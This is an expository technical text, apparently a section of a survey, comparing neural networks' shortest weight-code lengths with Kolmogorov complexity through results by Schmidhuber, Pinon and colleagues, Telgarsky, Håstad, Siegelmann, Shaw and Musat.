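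*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that three hidden units are enough to make the problem hard if the inputs are bits. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 5, 8, 9, 12 splits into 5 + 12 and 8 + 9. In one network that encodes the partition problem, each input bit puts one number into one of the two groups, and an extra input supplies the constant 1. If D is the difference between the two sums, the hidden units compute ReLU(D + 1), ReLU(D) and ReLU(D − 1), and the output unit adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1. The total is 1 if D = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. If the extra input is 0, the three terms cancel and the total is also 0. The network therefore always returns 0 if the list has no equal split.

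This shows that computing L\*(f) is hard too. Suppose a code reserves its shortest codeword for a network whose weights are all zero. The partition network then has the shortest possible L\*(f) exactly when its list has no equal split, so a fast algorithm for computing L\*(f) would also solve the partition problem. This difficulty comes from the domain. If the inputs could be any real numbers, an algorithm could check the eight on/off combinations of the three hidden units one by one, because the output is linear within each.

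For real inputs, the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that any general algorithm for deciding whether a ReLU network with two hidden layers ever returns anything but 0 has a running time that includes a power of the network's size, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. The same limit applies to deciding whether one hidden layer would be enough. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest number of hidden units for a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, even if the smaller network may use arbitrary real weights.

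Farrugia-Roberts cites an algorithm by Serra and colleagues (2020) that removes some units from multilayer ReLU networks while preserving the function over a given domain. A successful reduction gives a better upper bound on L\*(f), but the algorithm doesn't always reach the smallest network, so a much smaller one may exist even when it finds nothing to remove.

### Regularities that a code leaves unused

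Sometimes the weights follow a pattern that the code cannot exploit. Shaw and colleagues point out that different codes capture different kinds of regularity and that commonly used codes don't capture all of them. Suppose 100 weights are all equal to 1. A short loop could print them all, but a code with 16 bits per weight takes 1,600 bits. The sparse code that Musat uses saves space on zeros, but here it has to record the positions of 100 non-zero weights at almost 7 bits each, or about 660 bits plus some overhead.

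The same can happen with weights that look random. Software usually draws a network's starting weights from a pseudorandom generator, which computes them from a single number called the seed. A few lines of code and a 32-bit seed can reproduce millions of such weights, although an ordinary compression program would find no pattern in them.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, searched directly for short programs that print weights. He based the search on Leonid Levin's method, which runs many programs for limited times and gives shorter programs more time. Each program writes a list of weights, and the search keeps the list if the resulting network gets every training example right. The programs ran on a simple machine with 13 instructions, and Schmidhuber tested the search on a linear unit with 100 weights.

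One task was to learn, from only three training examples, to count the ones among 100 input bits. The other was to add up the positions of the ones, which requires weight number i to equal i. Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated both experiments and found the same solutions as Schmidhuber, although they went through the programs in a fixed order and he had chosen them at random.

The program found for the counting task has only four numbers: 1, 0, 2, 0. The instruction 1, 0 outputs the value stored at address 0 as the next weight, and 2, 0 jumps back to the start. The program begins at address 0, so the value stored there is its first number, 1. The loop repeats until all 100 weights are 1. For the other task, an eight-number program reserves a memory cell, adds 1 to it, outputs the result as the next weight, and jumps back to the addition.

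Piepenbrock and Brugman put the chance of guessing these programs at 1 in 74 and 1 in 34,341. A code based on these probabilities would use about 6 bits for the first list of weights and 15 for the second, compared with 1,600 bits at 16 bits per weight. The interpreter must then include the machine and its 13 instructions. When they replaced the instructions for reading inputs and writing outputs with ones that address the weights by position, the shortest program for the second task grew to nine numbers, and the search had to cover 227,417 programs instead of 34,341.

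Both solutions worked on inputs outside the three training examples. Schmidhuber concluded that, on certain toy problems, the method could generalize in ways that earlier neural network algorithms could not match, but that it needed much more work before it could scale. The two tasks suit the method unusually well because a very short program can print the correct weights. The results don't show how often this is true of the weights for practical tasks.

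The savings came from changing the code, not from choosing better weights for the same function. Such a linear unit has only one correct setting, because an input with a single 1 returns the corresponding weight. L(w) therefore equals L\*(f) in either code, and the first bracket of the slack is zero. For the counting task, the new code reduces L\*(f) from 1,600 bits to about 6, so the whole saving comes from the second bracket.

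*Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space* (Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber) later replaced the machine instructions with frequency coefficients, which describe a list of weights as a sum of waves. A few coefficients can describe many weights if neighbouring weights vary smoothly. Weights without such a pattern generally need as many coefficients as there are weights.

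## Simple functions whose shortest weight code is long

Schmidhuber's 13 instructions shortened L\*(f) for the counting task from 1,600 bits to about 6, but for networks without loops, no code can bring L\*(f) close to K(f) for every simple function. There are more functions than short codes, so some functions have no short code, and a short program can find one of them.

### More functions than short codes

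A function from two bits to one bit assigns one bit to each of four inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 binary strings are shorter than four bits, counting the empty string. Each string can be the weight code of at most one function, so at least one of the 16 functions has a shortest weight code of four bits or more.

For n input bits there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions and only 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 strings shorter than 2ⁿ bits. So for every n, at least one function has L\*(f) ≥ 2ⁿ, whatever the code and the family of networks. That alone doesn't refute the converse, because most functions on n bits have no short program either. But the following program computes a function that does:

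1. Go through all tables of 2ⁿ answers in alphabetical order, starting with the table that contains only zeros.
2. For each table, decode every weight code shorter than 2ⁿ bits, run the network on all 2ⁿ inputs, and compare its outputs with the table.
3. Stop at the first table that none of these networks matches, and return its entry for the input x.

We call this function gₙ. The count guarantees that the search reaches step 3, and each run in step 2 finishes because the networks have no loops. The program's text is the same for every n, so K(gₙ) is at most a constant plus the few bits that specify n. But L\*(gₙ) is at least 2ⁿ, because the search has ruled out every shorter code.

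At n = 20, the shortest weight code is at least 1,048,576 bits long. The number 20 takes 11 bits in the self-delimiting code that puts a string's length in front of it. If the interpreter and the search each take about 400 characters of Python, the whole program is around 6,400 bits long. The slack is therefore more than a million bits for every weight setting that computes g₂₀, whatever training method or compressor is used.

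Pinon and colleagues prove in their Theorem 22 that the ratio of the shortest code to the shortest program can grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. (Their proof understates the number of short codes as 2^(2ⁿ − 1), but the correct number is still smaller than the number of functions.) Their program can find n by counting the bits of its input, so a single program covers every n. K(gₙ) therefore stays below one fixed number while L\*(gₙ) grows without limit, which rules out any upper bound on L\*(f) that depends only on K(f).

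The proof uses codes for logic circuits, but the result also holds for neural networks, with a different constant factor. A few network nodes can implement each logic gate, and a fixed-size circuit can perform each floating-point operation.

gₙ needs about as long a code as a function on n bits ever does. Pinon and colleagues cite a theorem that every such function has a circuit with about 2ⁿ/n gates. Their code uses about 2n bits per gate, so no function on n bits needs much more than 2 × 2ⁿ bits.

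The gap remains even if the network is allowed some errors. In the proof of their Theorem 12, Pinon and colleagues change the search so that it rejects a table if any short code matches it on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs. Each network matches at most 2^(H(ε)2ⁿ) tables this closely, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). Codes shorter than about (1 − H(ε))2ⁿ bits therefore cannot match every table this closely. For an error rate of 10%, H(ε) is about 0.469. At n = 20, some function therefore has an equally short program, but every network that gets at least 90% of the inputs right has a code of at least about 557,000 bits.

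### Inputs of any size

With n input bits, L\*(f) is at most a constant times 2ⁿ. No such limit applies if the input can be any whole number. A ReLU network with a single input for that number, one hidden layer and weights of any length can reproduce any finite list of answers and return 0 for all larger numbers.

Suppose we list all weight codes in order of length and call the resulting networks N₀, N₁, N₂ and so on. We can then define a function D that disagrees with each network on at least one input. For input i, D returns 1 if Nᵢ returns 0, and 0 otherwise. The first few outputs might look like this:

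| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₀ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N₁ | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| N₂ | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| N₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

D has a short program, which finds the i-th code, runs that network on i and reverses the answer. But by Cantor's diagonal argument, no network on the list computes D, so L\*(D) is infinite.

We can stop the reversals early to get a function that some network does compute. Let D_m follow the same rule as long as the code of Nᵢ is shorter than m bits, and return 0 for all later inputs. D_m still differs from every network with a code shorter than m bits, so L\*(D_m) is at least m. L\*(D_m) is also finite, because D_m has only finitely many non-zero answers. The program for D_m needs only the fixed search routine and the number m, which may have a short description. For example, 10^(10¹⁰) in Python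 is `10**10**10`, which has ten characters, or 80 bits. A program of a few thousand bits therefore computes a function whose shortest weight code has at least 10^(10¹⁰) bits.

In this setting, L\*(f) can exceed h(K(f)) for every computable function h. For a whole number r, let m be one more than the largest of h(0), h(1), …, h(r). A program for D_m only needs to contain a program for h and the number r, which together take about 2 log₂ r bits plus a constant. For large enough r this total is less than r, so K(D_m) ≤ r and L\*(D_m) ≥ m > h(K(D_m)). Some function of K(f) does bound L\*(f), though no program can compute it. Only finitely many functions on the whole numbers have a program of at most k bits, so we can take the largest finite L\* among them as the bound.

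Blum (1967), in *On the size of machines*, proved a general theorem about restricted programming languages in which every program halts. A function can have a program in such a language and still have an unrestricted program that is shorter by more than any computable function chosen in advance.

### Programs with a time limit

The search for g₂₀ would have to run more than 10^315,652 networks. Even at n = 6, it would have to try about 2⁶⁴ codes, which would take almost 600 years at a billion codes per second. The argument would then guarantee only that the function's shortest code has at least 64 bits. This guaranteed minimum first exceeds the search program's own length, 6,400 bits, at n = 13, where the search covers about 2^8,192 codes. An obvious objection is therefore that the converse may still hold for all functions that a short program can compute in a reasonable time.

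Time-limited complexity makes this objection precise. For a function f, it is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) within t(n) steps for every n-bit input x. Pinon and colleagues use a limit proportional to nᶜ for a fixed c. With c = 2, a program gets on the order of a million steps on a 1,000-bit input. If a program runs out of time, their machine stops it and returns 0.

With this limit, the shortest weight code is longer than the shortest program by at most a factor of about nᶜ log² n, up to a constant. Their proof converts a program of ℓ bits into a circuit:

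1. It builds the program into a Turing machine by copying each of the interpreter's states once for every position in the program. The number of rules is then at most a constant times ℓ.
2. It converts the machine's run of t steps into a circuit. By a theorem of Pippenger and Fischer, which Schnorr refined, this takes at most a constant times t log t gates for each rule.
3. It writes out the circuit, using on the order of log n bits per gate to identify the gates that feed it.

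With t proportional to nᶜ, the product is ℓ × nᶜ log² n. Pinon and colleagues remark that a different simulation would remove one of the two log factors. The factor nᶜ appears because a circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each step of the computation, whereas a looped network could reuse the same weights.

The function gₙ is no longer simple under such a limit, because for large n no program of any length computes it within nᶜ steps. A machine can read at most about nᶜ bits of its program in that time, so a longer program would not help. The conversion would turn any program that computed gₙ in time into a weight code of polynomial length, but gₙ has no weight code shorter than 2ⁿ bits.

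A polynomial factor can still be very large. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, nᶜ log₂² n is about 100 million. Even without the constant, the theorem would allow a function with a 1,000-bit program to have a shortest weight code of 100 billion bits. This is an upper limit on the gap, and the theorem doesn't show that any function reaches it.

The largest gap that Pinon and colleagues can prove without further assumptions is much smaller and comes from parity. One program of constant length computes parity for all n in linear time. A circuit for parity needs at least n nodes, because changing any input bit changes the answer, and writing out n nodes takes on the order of n log n bits. For n = 1,024, their circuit code uses at least 23,574 bits, compared with 160 bits for a one-line Python program.

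### More training examples or longer codes

The main theorems of Pinon and colleagues, 12 to 17, are about how many training examples a learner needs if it picks the shortest description that agrees with every example. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so a number of examples proportional to L/ε makes it very unlikely that the learner picks such a function. For an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the learner needs about 70,000 examples if the description is 1,000 bits long, and about 69 million if it is a million bits long.

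Their Appendix B gives the corresponding results for code length, which are the ones that bear on the slack. The table shows the largest factor by which networks can do worse than programs on some function of n bits, leaving out constants:

| | Training examples (Theorems 12–14) | Code length (Theorems 22–24) |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | at least 2ⁿ/n | at least 2ⁿ |
| Time limit nᶜ, upper limit | nᶜ log² n | nᶜ log² n |
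| Time limit nᶜ, lower limit (c > 1) | n^(1−γ) for any γ > 0 | n log n |

The upper limit for training examples covers only the advantage provable from the general guarantee above, and the real advantage might be larger. The upper limit for code length does not have this restriction.

The proofs about training examples use the fact that a small circuit can fit a few examples, whatever their labels. With too few examples of parity, the learner picks a circuit with fewer than n nodes. Such a circuit ignores at least one input bit, so it is right on exactly half of all inputs.

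### Why the remaining gap is an open problem

With a time limit, the largest factor for code length is between n log n and nᶜ log² n. Nobody knows whether it ever grows like n^(1+γ) for some γ > 0. Pinon and colleagues show that either answer would settle a major question in complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time.

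If the factor does grow that fast, some problem in P needs circuits larger than linear size by a factor of at least n^τ, for some τ > 0. Researchers had looked for such a lower bound for decades, but in 2022 Pinon and colleagues knew of no bound better than linear for any problem in NP.

If the factor never grows faster than n^(1+γ) for any γ > 0, then P ≠ NP. The proof assumes P = NP and shows that the factor would then grow that fast. Ravi Kannan showed that for each k, a class of problems somewhat larger than NP contains one that circuits of size nᵏ cannot solve. If P equalled NP, this larger class would also equal P, so the problem would have a fast program of fixed length. With k = 2, its circuits would need more than n² gates, so the factor would grow faster than n^(1+γ) for some γ > 0.

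Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, so this proof is not much evidence for a large gap. Theorem 17 for training examples and Theorem 28 for code length assume instead that some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size. This assumption is more plausible and also appears in research on removing randomness from algorithms. We can apply such a problem to only the first a log₂ n bits of an n-bit input, which is 50 bits for n = 1,024 and a = 5. A program can solve this version in time polynomial in n, but circuits for it need a number of gates that grows like a power of n. A larger a gives a higher power, so if the assumption holds, the factor can exceed any fixed power of n when the time limit is high enough.

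This would refute the converse even for functions that short programs compute in polynomial time, but it still depends on an unproved assumption. The proved lower bound is only n log n.

### Odd or even with one hidden layer

If we restrict the number of layers, we can prove an exponential gap for a very easy function. The Python program `lambda x: x % 2` decides whether a whole number is odd, and it has 15 characters, or 120 bits. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 2^k − 1, and the network receives it as a single number. (If it received the binary digits, the last digit would be the answer.)

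A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a linear output computes a function made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit adds at most one bend. With m units there are at most m + 1 pieces. The correct answers are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so the function has to rise and fall alternately. Each of the 2^k − 1 steps between neighbouring numbers needs its own piece, which requires at least 2^k − 2 units. One more unit is enough. For k = 3, the following seven units give the right answer for every number from 0 to 7:

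ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 3) + 2 ReLU(x − 4) − 2 ReLU(x − 5) + 2 ReLU(x − 6).

For k = 20, a network of this kind needs at least 1,048,574 units. Each has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, so a code with 32 bits per parameter takes about 100 million bits.

A deep network can do the same task with very few units. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds it from a function that doubles numbers up to 1/2 and maps any larger x up to 1 to 2(1 − x). Three ReLU units can compute this function:

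ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)).

To test whether a whole number is odd, we divide it by 2^k and apply the function k times. Each application halves the denominator and doesn't change whether the numerator is odd or even. After k applications the denominator is 1, and the result is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. For k = 3, the number 3 becomes 3/8, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1, so it is odd. The number 6 becomes 6/8, then 2/4, 2/2 and 0, so it is even.

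For k = 20, this takes 60 units with 140 parameters, or 4,480 bits at 32 bits per parameter. The code for the network with one hidden layer is more than 20,000 times as long. A looped network could reuse the same three units for all k applications.

Telgarsky's proof also covers networks that make mistakes. If a function has t straight pieces and we read values of at least 1/2 as "odd", the number line splits into at most 2t stretches with one answer each. In any stretch that contains three or more numbers, at least a third of the answers are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least (2^k − 4t)/(3 × 2^k). For k = 20, a network with one hidden layer of 131,071 units gets at least one number in six wrong.

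Depth helps because adding two functions only adds their numbers of pieces, while applying one function to the output of another can multiply them. With l layers of at most m ReLU units each, a network has at most (2m)^l pieces. For k = 43, Telgarsky's theorem implies that two layers need more than 524,288 units each to bring the error below one sixth, whereas the same lower limit for four layers is only 512. (He counts the output unit as a layer.)

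Telgarsky's function may seem unnaturally jagged, since its slope reaches 2^k when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves an exponential difference in size between networks with two and three layers using less jagged functions of d inputs, whose slope grows only polynomially with d. These functions are still specially built. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such results don't show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep network.

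The figure of 100 million bits for the shallow network also depends on the choice of code. The network's outgoing weights are nearly all 2 or −2 and its biases increase in equal steps, so a short loop could print them all. The same is true of parity. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later version of Telgarsky's construction in which the deep network has on the order of k³ units but only d + 4 distinct parameters, where d is the number of inputs.

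Suppose a weight code can be any program that prints a network in polynomial time. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) proves that such networks solve exactly the problems in P. For each problem in P, one fixed program then prints the networks for all n, so the weight code needs only that program and n. Parity is in P, so it no longer has a long code. But the counting argument also applies to this code, so it has its own version of gₙ, whose shortest code still has at least 2ⁿ bits.

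### Functions that need enormous weights

Even a single threshold unit may need a long code if its weights have to be very large. Suppose the inputs are the binary digits of two three-bit numbers, and the unit should output 1 if the first number is greater. The unit can do this with weights 4, 2 and 1 for the first number and −4, −2 and −1 for the second. The leading digit must outweigh all the later ones together, so with n inputs the largest whole-number weight has to be around 2^(n/2).

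In *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, Håstad constructs a function that needs even larger weights. Its input is a list of n values, each 1 or −1, where n = 2^m. We can read the list as the table of a function on m bits and compare it with n fixed patterns, one for each subset of the m bits. Each pattern is the table of the parity of the bits in its subset, written with 1 and −1. The patterns are in a fixed order, from the smallest subsets to the largest. For each pattern, we count the positions where it agrees with the input and subtract the number where it disagrees. The function returns the sign of the last difference that isn't zero.

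A threshold unit can compute this by multiplying the differences by 1, n + 1, (n + 1)², and so on. No difference is larger than n, so the last one that isn't zero outweighs all the earlier ones combined. These multipliers are far larger than necessary, but Håstad proves that any unit for this function must have very large weights. He constructs a series of inputs, each of which forces one pattern's multiplier to be well above the previous pattern's. If the pattern's subset has s bits, where s is at least 3, its multiplier must be more than 2^(s−1) − 1 times the previous one. The average subset has m/2 bits, so over n patterns these factors multiply to roughly 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n).

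For n = 1,024, Håstad's theorem implies that every whole-number weight is at least 2^3,752. Writing out 1,024 such weights in binary takes about 3.8 million bits. A program for the function is short, because the same rule works for every n, and it needs only about a million additions to compare the input with all the patterns. The theorem is close to the best possible, because weights below about 2^4,102 are enough for any threshold function on 1,024 inputs.

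Some of the 3.8 million bits are avoidable. Håstad cites an upper bound of 2^(n²) on the number of threshold functions on n inputs. A code that numbers these functions would need at most n² bits, or 1,048,576 bits for n = 1,024. There are also at least 2^(n²/2) of them, so by the counting argument, any code needs at least about 524,000 bits for some threshold function on 1,024 inputs.

The weights can be much smaller if the network can have more units. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov show in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* that two layers of unweighted threshold units can replace any single threshold unit, and that the number of units grows only polynomially with n. More generally, d + 1 unweighted layers can replace d layers with arbitrary weights. Maass proves that somewhat larger and deeper networks with only the weights −1, 0 and 1 can compute the same functions as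 constant-depth networks with real weights and binary inputs. These conversions move information from the weights into the wiring, which the code must also describe, so they don't necessarily make the code shorter.

### Counting bits instead of weights

A network with few units may still have a very long code, because its weights can hold a lot of information. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions on n bits need circuits with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. Work by He and Papakonstantinou shows that on the order of 2^(n/2) ReLU units are enough for every function, even if each unit has only a constant number of inputs. Their networks do this with very precise weights.

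For n = 40, the construction splits the input into two halves of 20 bits. For each of the 2²⁰ possible first halves, one weight stores the answers for all second halves as a number with 2²⁰ binary digits. The network selects the number that matches the first half, then strips off its digits one at a time until it reaches the answer for the second half. This takes about two million steps, each with a small fixed number of units, whereas 2ⁿ/n is about 27 billion.

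About a million weights with about a million digits each hold 2⁴⁰ bits in total, the length of the function's complete table. A network of this kind could compute g₄₀ with only millions of units, but its code would still have at least 1.1 trillion bits.

He and Papakonstantinou therefore propose measuring a network by the number of bits in the numerators and denominators of its weights. By this measure, some functions on n bits need more than 2^(n−1)/n bits, which agrees with Shannon's result up to a constant factor. This bound is smaller than the 2ⁿ bits from the counting argument because their measure leaves out the wiring.

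Networks of threshold units can store far less in each weight. Maass (1994), in *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, studies a network's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every possible list of yes-or-no answers, given suitable weights. Earlier work had shown that the VC dimension of threshold networks with w weights grows at most in proportion to w log w, and Maass proves that some networks reach that rate. Each weight can therefore account for log w bits of the answers, up to a constant factor. Deep ReLU networks can exceed this rate if their weights are precise enough. The networks of He and Papakonstantinou have on the order of 2^(n/2) weights and can produce any list of answers for all 2ⁿ inputs, so their VC dimension grows in proportion to w². Telgarsky cites a limit for ReLU networks that depends only on a network's width and depth, not on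 the precision of its weights. He and Papakonstantinou don't know of any learning algorithm that uses the extra precision.

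## When a short program does guarantee a short weight code

The search program for gₙ has to decode every short weight code and run every resulting network to the end. If some decodings or networks never finish, neither does the search, and the counting argument no longer yields a simple function with a long code. A short program can then guarantee a short weight code for every function that the networks can compute. If every decoding and every network has to finish, the guarantee requires further conditions, such as a limit on the program's running time.

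### Weights that a short program can print

Suppose f has a finite domain, and at least one setting of 32-bit weights in a given architecture computes it. We can turn any program for f into a program that prints weights for f:

1. Go through all weight settings in a fixed order.
2. For each setting, run the network on every input and compare its outputs with those of the program for f.
3. Print the first setting that matches on every input, and stop.

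If we start from the shortest program for f, the new program consists of those K(f) bits, a description of the architecture and a fixed search routine. For the weights w that it prints,

K(w) ≤ K(f) + K(architecture) + c.

Conversely, any program that prints w becomes a program for f once we add the architecture and the interpreter. The lowest K(w) among all weight settings that compute f therefore differs from K(f) by at most the number of bits needed to specify the architecture, plus a constant.

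For example, suppose f is the parity of seven bits and the network has two hidden layers of 40 units each, as in the architecture that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied. The program for parity takes 160 bits, the layer sizes take a few dozen more, and the interpreter and search routine take about 6,400 bits of Python. A program of about 6,600 bits can therefore output weights that compute parity. The plain code for those weights takes 64,032 bits, about ten times as many. The search may try up to 2^64,032 settings, but running time doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity.

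On an infinite domain, the search can reject a setting at its first wrong output but can never confirm that a setting is correct on every input. If no setting computes f, the search ends without printing anything. For example, no setting of a single threshold unit computes the parity of two bits.

### Short programs for weights with long codes

The search argument is compatible with the counting argument because K(w) allows any program as a description of w, while L(w) allows only the codewords of one particular code. The counting argument showed that g₂₀ has a short program but that its shortest weight code is at least 1,048,576 bits long. Suppose step 1 goes through the weight codes in order of length, so that the search prints the weights with the shortest code. The program for g₂₀ takes about 6,400 bits, including the interpreter, and the second search adds about 3,200. So a program of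 about 9,600 bits prints weights whose shortest code is over a million bits long.

Suppose we switch to a code in which every program that prints weights is a codeword. If the decoder stops each program after a fixed time, this doesn't help, because the new code has its own version of gₙ. If the decoder has no time limit, some programs never finish, and the search for gₙ gets stuck on them. The converse then holds, and L\*(f) is at most K(f) plus the number of bits needed to specify the architecture, plus a constant. But such a code is of little practical use. No program can compute L\*(f) for it, because that would amount to computing K(f) up to a small error, and no general method finds the shortest codewords.

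The alternative is to keep a code that is easy to decode and allow networks that run forever on some inputs. A looped network can simulate a universal machine, with the program stored in its weights. A construction converts the program directly into these weights, so no search is needed.

### A program in the digits of one weight

Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, use Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks, which are as powerful as Turing machines if their weights are rational. The number of units does not depend on how long the computation takes. In particular, one fixed network can simulate a universal Turing machine.

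Their proofs also show that a single weight can hold the program. One construction simulates a Turing machine with an extra read-only tape. The weight encodes the tape's contents in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. For example, the string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. The network copies this weight into a unit before the simulation starts.

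Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 makes the number easy for the network to read. If the first digit is 1, the number lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if the first digit is 3, it is at least 3/4. The units clip their weighted sums to the range from 0 to 1, so a unit that computes 4x − 2 outputs exactly 0 for a first digit of 1 and exactly 1 for a first digit of 3. For 55/64, 4x − 2 is about 1.44, which the unit clips to 1. The network then subtracts the digit 3 from 4x, which leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, and reads the next digit the same way.

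If the extra tape holds a program for the universal machine, only this weight changes from one function to another. A code for this family of networks only has to list the program's bits, so L\*(f) is at most K(f) plus a constant. This is the strongest form of the converse, but it requires a weight with as many digits as the program has bits, and units that store values just as precisely.

Balcázar and colleagues mainly study weights with infinitely many digits. They measure the information in such a weight by how many bits a program needs to produce its first n digits in polynomial time. If this number grows like log n, networks that run in polynomial time solve exactly the problems that ordinary polynomial-time programs can solve with about log n bits of advice, an extra string that depends only on the length of the input. If a fixed number of bits is enough, these networks solve exactly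 the problems in P. The paper also proves that networks can always solve new problems when their weights are allowed to contain sufficiently more information. These results compare classes of problems and ignore polynomial differences in running time, so they don't give a code length for any single network.

### A program in a transformer's prompt

Real networks store each weight in a few bits, so a long program has to be spread over many weights. Shaw and colleagues do this with a transformer, which splits its input into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers stored in the weights. Each layer then uses attention to move information between positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small layered network, to process each position separately.

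Their construction places extra prompt tokens in front of the input, and each token's embedding contains one bit of the program, written as 1 or −1. The positions act as the cells of a Turing machine's tapes. At each step, attention reads the symbol under the machine's head, and the MLP looks up the rule that applies, writes the new symbol and moves the head's marker. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of steps, R_t, and the number of prompt tokens equals the amount of memory, R_s. A compiler called ALTA generates the weights from a description of the machine.

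Their Theorem 1 states that a code exists for which

L\*(f) ≤ K_R(f) + c,

where K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within R_t steps and R_s memory cells. The constant c doesn't depend on the program or the limits. As the limits grow, K_R(f) falls to K(f), again up to a constant. With any fixed limits the network always finishes, so the counting argument still applies, but the functions it produces have no short program within those limits.

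The proof of Theorem 1 uses a code designed for its own construction. A setting that simulates a program of ℓ bits gets a codeword of ℓ bits. Settings outside the construction get no codeword, so the code would be useless for an ordinary trained transformer. Shaw and colleagues note that simulating a Turing machine can waste the transformer's ability to do arithmetic and to work in parallel, and they recommend more flexible codes.

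Their Theorem 2 gives a similar guarantee for a more general code, in which groups of weights share a probability distribution with several peaks. This code transmits a distribution over weights instead of exact weights, and its length is an average. If the shared distribution has narrow peaks of equal height at −1 and 1, each bit of the program adds one bit to the code length. With a single bell curve centred on zero, making the sign reliable takes far more than one bit. Embeddings beyond the end of the program don't affect the function, so the code leaves them random, which adds nothing to its length. The layers also have to share their weights, or the code length would grow with the number of steps.

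### What each part of the code saves

Shaw and colleagues also work out how long the code becomes with more common methods. Quantization restricts the embeddings to a few values, adaptive prefix length uses only as many prompt tokens as the program needs, and shared layers all use the same weights. The table gives their upper bounds on the code length for a program of ℓ bits, omitting an additive constant. In the example, ℓ is 6,400, and R_s and R_t are both a million. Each prompt token is one 16-bit number when there is no quantization, and each layer has 10,000 16-bit weights.

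| Quantization | Adaptive prefix length | Shared layers | Upper bound | Example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ℓ + log R_s | 6,420 |
| No | Yes | Yes | O(ℓ) + log R_s | 102,420 |
| No | No | Yes | O(R_s) | 16 million |
| No | No | No | O(R_s) + O(R_t) | 160 billion |

The log R_s term accounts for the bits that state the length of the prompt. Without quantization, the code is longer than the program by a constant factor. Without an adaptive prefix, the code also spends bits on memory that the program never uses, and without shared layers it spends bits on every step of the computation. The bits for the steps are by far the largest addition in the example, and they have the same cause as the factor nᶜ in the comparison of programs with circuits.

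The bound also depends on which weights hold the program. If the program is in the MLP weights instead of the prompt, the layer width in Shaw and colleagues' construction grows in proportion to ℓ, so the number of weights grows like ℓ² and the bound becomes O(ℓ²) + log R_s. When ℓ is 6,400 bits, ℓ² is about 41 million. The matrices are highly structured, but their rank also grows with ℓ, so the standard method of writing a large matrix as a product of two thin ones does not help much. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this may be a problem for standard methods of compressing MLPs, though a better construction or code might avoid the quadratic growth.

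Shaw and colleagues' theorems cover transformer encoders, which process the whole input at once. Language models usually use decoders, which generate text one token at a time and reuse the same weights for each token. A decoder can therefore run longer without more weights, even if its layers don't share any. Shaw and colleagues leave the construction for decoders to future work, because a decoder's attention can't update a tape in the same way.

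These guarantees apply only to the weight setting with the shortest codeword for each function. L\*(f) is short if even one setting that computes f has a short codeword, and the codewords of the other settings can be much longer than their own Kolmogorov complexity. For this reason, Shaw and colleagues warn that such a code isn't necessarily useful for comparing networks that weren't trained to have short codewords. In their parity experiment, standard training did not find the setting with a short codeword that they had constructed by hand.

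### Looped transformers with limited precision

Musat's looped transformer avoids the quadratic overhead, even though it stores the program in its MLP weights. It adds an empty position to its context after every loop, so its memory can grow for as long as it runs. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and has a fixed maximum magnitude.

His main theorem concerns the size of the weights. Divide each weight by δ, raise its absolute value to a power p of at least 1, and add up the results. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay, a common part of training, keeps small. Let S(f) be the smallest such sum among all settings that compute f. Then

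S(f) / (K(f) / log₂ K(f)) → 1 as K(f) → ∞.

Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a setting with a small sum has few non-zero weights. For a function whose complexity K is a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000.

One half of the proof is the sparse code that lists the positions of the non-zero weights. For the other half, Musat must store an n-bit program in about n/log₂ n non-zero weights. Each weight's value holds only a fixed number of bits, so most of the information has to be in the weights' positions. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with exactly two non-zero entries, both equal to δ, has 120 possible arrangements, enough to store 6 bits. A larger matrix has more possible positions, so each non-zero entry can store more bits.

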